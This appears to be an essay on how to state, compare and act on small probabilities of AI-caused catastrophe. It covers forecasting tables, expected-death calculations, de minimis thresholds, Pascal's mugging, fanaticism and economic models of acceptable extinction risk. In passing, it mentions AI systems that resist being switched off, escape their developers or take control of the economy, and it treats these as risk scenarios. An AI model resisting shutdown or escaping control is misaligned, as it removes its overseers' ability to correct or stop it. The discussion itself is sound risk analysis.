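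The period and the conditions matter as well. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These were the median answers for two different speeds of AI progress up to 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
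| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, although the event is the same in every cell. The label "slow" also needs care. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticizes an earlier version of the panel's scenarios because the slowest one already described something close to AGI.

Simple division isn't a safe way to convert a probability from one time horizon to another. If the risk were the same every year, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.04% by the end of 2030. They gave 0.0001%, about 400 times less, because they thought nearly all the danger would come after 2030.

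Anyone giving an estimate should also state what they assume people will do. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a space mission would deflect it. The probability of disaster would be close to zero only because of the mission, so cancelling the mission because of that number would be a fatal mistake. Similarly, a low P(doom) may already assume years of safety work, and someone may then cite it as a reason to skip that work. Morris recommends asking how likely an outcome is under each of several policies.

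Someone who has no exact figure can give a range or a bound in powers of ten. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" is more honest than "0.37%" if the speaker can't justify the second decimal place. "Below 1 in 1,000" is enough if the speaker only wants to deny that the risk is large. The range shouldn't start at 0, because no evidence could then raise its lower end.

Forecasters can also express doubt about a model by quoting odds as a bookmaker does. The chances implied by a bookmaker's odds on all the horses in a race normally add up to more than 100%. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) proposes that forecasters do the same when their model may be wrong, since flawed models often underestimate rare events. A forecaster could quote 3% for a catastrophe and 99% for no catastrophe. These add up to 102%, and the extra two points show how much the forecaster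 distrusts the model. If both figures are read as upper limits, the risk is between 1% and 3%. This method might suit people who think any single number for AI risk is a pretence.

Percentages below 1% are awkward because readers have to count decimal places. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 5 in 10,000, for these risks. It warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers see the bigger number and think the second risk is greater. Using the same denominator throughout avoids this. Expressed as chances in a million, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction caused by AI are 1 by 2030 and 3,800 by 2100, and the experts' estimate for 2100 is 30,000.

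The evidence on formats is mixed, though. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research, so giving both is a reasonable precaution. The same review reports that people deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made few errors when shown the probability of winds above that speed, and many more when shown the probability of winds below it. A forecaster should therefore tell someone worried about a 0.1% risk that there is a "0.1% chance of catastrophe" rather than a "99.9% chance of safety".

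Words express probabilities less reliably than numbers unless they have defined meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities of 66–100%, "unlikely" for 0–33%, "very unlikely" for 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0–1%. But the lowest category covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, a difference that matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. A scale for AI catastrophe would need several more steps below 1%, preferably with the numbers printed beside the words.

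The IPCC also reports its confidence in a finding separately from the probability, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Rowe and Beard similarly recommend confidence measures for estimates of existential risk. Two people might both say 1%, one after months of studying particular scenarios and the other because it seemed suitably small. A listener can tell the two estimates apart only if both people explain what their estimates are based on. They should also say what would change their estimates, and by roughly how much, since a person who can't think of anything that would raise their estimate may be treating the probability as exactly zero.

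Jensen Huang's "0% chance" gave a date but almost none of this other information. Here is how someone with his general outlook could put it. The numbers, reasons and conditions are illustrative and are not Huang's own:

> "I think the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2030 is below 1 in 100,000, assuming companies keep testing their systems and can still shut them down. This is a judgment based on how hard it would be to kill everyone in four years, not a calculation, and I have only moderate confidence in it. If a system escaped its developers and they couldn't stop it for a week, I'd raise my estimate to at least 1 in 1,000. The estimate doesn't cover what happens after 2030, or people losing control of AI and surviving."

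## When a very small probability may be ignored in a decision

Cromwell's rule applies to beliefs, so a person can follow it and still act as if a very unlikely event were impossible. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that the dam upstream will fail this year, and buys no flood insurance. Because her estimate isn't zero, she can raise it and buy the insurance if engineers find a crack in the dam.

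A government that leaves AI catastrophe out of its plans because it puts the risk at one in a million can reverse that decision later, provided somebody keeps looking at the evidence.

### Expected deaths

The usual way to decide whether a small probability matters is to calculate an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Yann LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe makes a good example. If the catastrophe is extinction and 8.2 billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is:

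0.0001 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000

A 0.01% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820,000 expected deaths, about the population of San Francisco. LeCun put the chance "below" 0.01%, so his estimate implies fewer than that. At one in a million the figure falls to 8,200, and at one in a billion to about 8.

The calculation gives the size of the danger but doesn't show that any particular precaution is worthwhile. That also depends on what the precaution costs, whether it works, and which benefits of AI people would lose. Suppose governments consider delaying advanced AI by a year to make it safer, and the extra work would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die because of the delay.

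| Risk of extinction without the delay | Expected lives the delay saves | Lives the delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | 600,000 |
| 1% | 8.2 million | 600,000 |
| 10% | 82 million | 600,000 |

The two sides balance at a risk of about 0.07%. Someone who accepts LeCun's ceiling can therefore give the risk its full weight and still oppose this delay. The other inputs matter just as much. If the safety work achieved nothing, the delay would be a mistake in every row, and if the delay let a more reckless developer take the lead, it could raise the risk.

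The table also counts only deaths among people alive now, so it leaves out future generations and any permanent loss of human control that people survive.

### De minimis thresholds

Some people propose going further and treating a risk as zero in a decision once its probability falls below a fixed level, known as a de minimis threshold. The idea grew out of a puzzle about gambling, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713 (Stanford Encyclopedia, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). In the standard version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), and the number of possible results is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

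Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very small probabilities "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The French naturalist Buffon later thought people could reasonably treat a chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, according to *St Petersburg paradox* (2017). He took the figure from mortality tables, where it was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, a danger that such men ignored. With Buffon's threshold, only the first 13 tosses of the St Petersburg game count, and the game is worth $13.

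Buffon's threshold happens to equal LeCun's ceiling, so Buffon could have ignored any risk that LeCun's estimate allows.

Modern regulators often use lower thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death of about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration approved two dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk to a user at no more than 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court overruled the agency in 1987, finding that the law's ban on colour additives that cause cancer had no exception for trivial risks.

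These thresholds are for the risk to one person, and they don't carry over easily to extinction. If 8.2 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 8,200 die annually and humanity survives. If they all share a single one-in-a-million annual risk, the expected number of deaths is the same, but nobody dies in most years and everyone dies if the event happens.

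Some regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least ten people, but only 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least 100. The allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten. If this pattern continued up to the world's population of 8.2 billion, the limit would be about 1 in 67 billion trillion a year. Nobody could show that any technology met that limit, so a threshold for extinction needs some other justification.

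### Arguments for ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) defends Bernoulli's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who always maximize expected utility (roughly, expected value measured by how much outcomes matter to them) will sometimes end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason, because they keep paying for long shots.

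One argument for ignoring very small probabilities is that you only live once. People often defend expected value as a policy for the long run, since gains and losses average out over enough gambles. But a bet that succeeds one time in a trillion won't average out in a human lifetime. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) grants that this argument has some force when people are deciding about their own lives, but argues that it has less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of a vast number of people, and across all those choices even very unlikely bets will sometimes succeed.

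Neither side's argument in that exchange applies well to extinction. Humanity also lives only once, so it can't make up for extinction by winning other bets. And small extinction risks accumulate. If people took 10,000 separate gambles, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37%.

Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argued in 2014 that people may ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore an outcome with probability zero, but people can't calculate probabilities with perfect accuracy, so any rule they can follow has to allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. Smith's preferred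 version lets the threshold shrink to suit the decision, so it doesn't always exclude very unlikely outcomes.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to fix a definite probability, and that this sometimes gives us good reason to round down to zero. Rounding down is sensible when every probability the evidence allows is tiny, but risky when some of them aren't. For example, if you find it equally plausible that the chance of a disaster is 1 in a trillion or 1 in 1,000, your overall probability is about 1 in 2,000.

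Intuition is little help in choosing a threshold. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Few people would defend those judgments on reflection.

### Why a fixed threshold causes trouble

Any particular threshold seems arbitrary, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, because a critic can always ask why it isn't ten times higher or lower. A more serious objection is that people can describe the same danger in larger or smaller pieces. EA Forum's example is a 1% risk of catastrophe per century. If the risk is constant, it has all of these descriptions:

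| Period | Risk in that period |
|---|---|
| A century | 1 in 100 |
| A year | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A day | About 1 in 3.6 million |
| A minute | About 1 in 5.2 billion |

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening over a century, spread evenly across that time. A threshold of one in a million would require a planner to act if they calculate the risk per year, but allow them to ignore it if they calculate it per day. LeCun's ceiling is ambiguous in the same way because he didn't say what period it covers. If it covers a century, it comes to about one in a million a year.

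People can also divide a risk among themselves. Suppose 100 companies each build an AI system with a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Under Buffon's threshold, each company may ignore its own contribution, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 1,000, or 8.2 million expected deaths.

The chance of dying on any one drive is minute, but people commit to wearing a seat belt because they want to reduce the risk of all their drives together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* therefore agrees with the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that wearing one isn't fanatical. But it rejects their further inference that intuition also supports arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

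A defender of thresholds can answer that the threshold should apply to the total risk from a whole policy. For AI, that would mean adding up the risk from every developer's systems over many years. This is a reasonable fix, though somebody still has to decide how many years and whose systems to include.

Outcomes can also be split. Extinction can be divided into extinction by a virus on a Monday, by a virus on a Tuesday, and so on, until the probability of each version falls below the threshold. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a fix for this in a paper on tiny probabilities. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ones at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. Splitting extinction into versions then makes no difference, because all the versions are ranked together at the bad end.

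Ignoring probabilities below a threshold means treating nearly equal risks very differently. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a policy with a 1 in 10,001 chance of killing everyone may count as harmless, while a slightly larger chance counts against the policy. A threshold also doesn't stop very small probabilities from affecting decisions, since a person who ignores chances of 0.00001 or less must still take seriously one of 0.000011.

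Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that once a person has excluded a possibility, they will refuse every bet on it. By the same logic, someone who treats a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal disease as zero has no reason to accept a free vaccine. Expected value handles this case better, because a tiny risk can be worth removing when doing so has little downside.

### Pascal's mugging

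People who never round small probabilities down to zero are vulnerable to a different trick, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "Pascal's mugging" in 2009. *Re: Pascal's Mugging* (2023) quotes a summary in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts that he will. The mugger answers that even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest, a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile. If the wallet holds £100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of £200,000 has an expected value of £200.

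Pascal says that such a large payment is even less likely. The mugger points out that, for any probability above zero, some finite reward is large enough to make the deal worth taking. If the wallet is worth v and the probability is p, the mugger only has to promise more than v/p.

The argument of Pascal's mugger needs two assumptions. The probability that he will deliver the promised reward must be above zero, because otherwise no reward would have a higher expected value than the wallet. Value must also be unbounded, so that he can always name a big enough reward. The first assumption follows from Cromwell's rule, since a mugger with magical powers isn't a logical contradiction. Many ethical theories imply the second, for example by counting every additional happy life as equally good.

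Pascal's Wager, Pascal's own argument for believing in God, works similarly, with an infinite reward. Any ordinary positive probability of eternal bliss makes the expected value infinite. This is one reason Hájek and Jackson, in a chapter on the Wager, examine cases where the probability is zero, infinitesimal or extremely low.

Pascal could refuse the mugger without breaking Cromwell's rule by lowering his probability as the promise grows. If he always gives a promise to multiply his money by N less than a 1 in N chance of being kept, no promise is worth the wallet. This is a natural response to a stranger in an alley, who could say any number as easily as another. It is harder to justify when the size of the prize comes from physics or population estimates.

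Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer another reply within ordinary decision theory. They think a person can discount a tiny chance of a great reward when there are many other, symmetric possibilities. For example, a second, silent mugger might grant the same reward only to people who keep their wallets. If that is just as likely, the two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the £100 to consider. The reply fails when there is a reason to think one possibility is more likely than its opposite.

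### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Philosophers call the view behind the mugger's argument "fanaticism". On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger good such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure good.

Wilkinson illustrates the problem with a choice between two charities. A donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria with certainty or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research donation has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist. Even if that chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value would favour the research, though the donation would almost certainly produce none of those lives and one person would die of malaria.

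Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a series of trades. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability, then 1,000 years on the same terms, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the one before, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than one time in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

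There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpalatable:

- **Recklessness.** You accept every trade, and so prefer an almost worthless ticket to a certain year of life. This is essentially fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point you refuse to give up a sliver of probability, however much the devil offers in return.
- **Non-transitivity.** You say that each ticket is better than the one before, but deny that the last is better than the first.

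If the prizes in the St Petersburg game are units of value instead of dollars, a reckless person values the game more than any prize she could win. Whatever she wins, she would trade it for another play, even though she knows she would want to trade the next prize too.

An agent who never ignores a small probability becomes obsessed with infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible to create. They could use their resources to build an excellent finite society, but they spend almost everything on research into infinite value. Each failure makes them surer that the research is hopeless, but they never stop because they never become completely certain. Cromwell's rule is harmless as advice about belief, but in this example, combining it with unbounded value leads a civilisation to use its resources ruinously.

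Timidity avoids this, most simply by placing an upper limit on how good things can get. Near the limit, though, extra good counts for almost nothing. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life brings you very close to the limit, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person may have to choose the first, to avoid a 50% chance of one extra second of misery.

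Timidity also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, the importance of helping somebody today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. That depends partly on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, so a donor might have to find out about their lives before choosing a charity.

Wilkinson raises a related dilemma. Suppose someone prefers a sure gain to a gamble. Doubling the value of every gain in both options seemingly shouldn't change that preference. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or become absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Someone that sensitive would, for some pair of probabilities as close together as you like, consider an astronomical benefit at the lower probability no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

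Non-transitivity has its own well-known problem. If you think each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before but prefer the first to the final one, he can charge you a penny for each trade, another penny to return to the first ticket, and then start again.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that doubt about ethics may favour recklessness. Suppose you are 99% sure that value has a limit and give a 1% probability to a theory on which it doesn't. If you treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximize expected utility, the unlimited theory will determine your choice whenever the stakes are high enough. This would be hard to avoid if you could never give a moral theory a probability of exactly zero. Beckstead and Thomas say the result could equally be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty.

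### Whether concern about AI is Pascalian

The comparison critics sometimes make between concern about AI and Pascal's mugging fails for people who put the risk between 1% and 20%. A 20% chance of death is worse than a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, and 1% is 100 times Buffon's threshold. Someone with these estimates can think the danger serious without assuming infinite value or even counting future generations, because at 1% the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 82 million.

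A critic can still argue that the estimates are too high, but that is a disagreement about the evidence, and calling the conclusion Pascalian doesn't help settle it. Likewise, Richard Chappell's argument from a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years would be Pascalian only if the resulting chance of catastrophe were minute.

The charge is stronger when the probability is very small. If the risk is one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 0.008, and nobody would restrict an industry to prevent that. An advocate could reply that the future might contain 10¹⁶ people, so a one-in-a-trillion risk amounts to 10,000 expected lost lives. With a large enough guess about the future population, the same argument would justify action at any probability above zero. Like the mugger's offer, it relies entirely on the size of the stakes.

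Hiller and Hasan's reply also applies at such low probabilities. A restriction on AI might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, perhaps by delaying a technology that would have stopped a pandemic, and nobody could tell which chance was larger. An estimate of 5% or 10% normally rests on specific reasons, such as systems that resist being switched off, so the chances of preventing and causing extinction no longer automatically cancel out.

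The probability that one person's action makes a difference can be tiny even when the risk is large. If the risk is 10%, a treaty between governments might reduce it by a whole percentage point, while a $50 donation might reduce it by one part in a trillion. Of these two choices, only the donor's may look Pascalian. But large efforts consist of many small contributions, so if every donor followed a rule of ignoring their own, they would repeat the mistake of the 100 companies.

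AI enthusiasts can also reason like the mugger. Someone who argues that the possibility of unlimited wealth from AI justifies almost any risk of extinction is letting enormous stakes overwhelm the probabilities, as happens in some economists' models.

### How much risk economists would accept

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled the choice between faster growth and a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extended his approach to dangers that appear later. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses between two futures. In the first, AI never takes control and poses no risk of extinction, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the second, AI takes over and runs the economy, and consumption grows by 30% a year unless the AI's goals turn out to be wrong, in which case everyone dies at once.

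In both models the result depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called relative risk aversion, written θ. If consumption is C times the minimum needed to survive, its utility in Growiec and Prettner's model is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C. Utility can grow without limit if θ is 1 or less, but it can never exceed 1/(θ − 1) if θ is greater than 1. For example, a person with θ = 1.5 can never have a utility above 2, however rich they become. The table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept, with future utility discounted at 3% a year.

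| Risk aversion (θ) | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

The first row is an example of fanaticism. With θ = 0.7 and 30% growth, the total value of a good future is infinite, so the planner would accept a 99.9999% chance of killing everyone for the remaining chance of endless growth. With θ = 2, the planner would refuse the same growth if it carried a 1 in 50,000 risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 because most studies of individual behavior give values above 1. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a person's attitude to gambles over money is a good guide to how humanity should treat the risk of its own extinction.

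Jones likewise found that when θ is above 1, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". He also considered that AI might cure diseases and so reduce deaths. Growiec and Prettner leave this possibility out of their main results, but admit that it would make the gamble more attractive under any of their assumptions.

The figure of 0.28% also depends on how rich people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the survival minimum. At θ = 1.5, people that rich already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even unlimited wealth could add only about half a per cent and would justify only a small risk. By the same formula, the acceptable risk would be about 6% if consumption today were only 100 times the minimum, and about 20% if it were ten times the minimum.

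Growth and discounting matter less for a risk that comes at the start. If AI raised growth to only 5% a year, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would fall from 0.28% to 0.11%. Discounting has a larger effect when extinction is certain but comes later. At a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept AI that brings 30% growth and then kills everyone, as long as people survive for at least 196 years first. At a 1% rate, the minimum is 613 years.

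With this discounting, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5% as much as a year today, so the 0.28% doesn't depend on trillions of people in the distant future. A person can therefore reject Pascalian arguments completely and still find a 1% risk unacceptable, if they share the model's other assumptions.

The model also omits some choices that real governments have. Its planner must either take the gamble or give up this kind of AI for good, and cannot wait 20 years for a safer version. Waiting would often be better than either option.

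Growiec and Prettner also calculated how much the planner would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI development. At θ = 1, eliminating a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever. They add that even LeCun's estimate of 0.01% would justify paying at least 10% of consumption a year, but this is misleading. They represented his estimate as a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives, a 1% chance that it then takes control, and about a 2% chance that extinction follows. The payment is for removing the 2% risk after a takeover has happened. Removing an overall risk of 0.01% would be worth far less.

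They conclude from these results that the world spends much too little on AI safety. They assume in their calculations that the payment would eliminate the risk. If nobody knows how to make AI safe, a planner willing to give up most of the world's consumption could still buy only more research or a halt to development.
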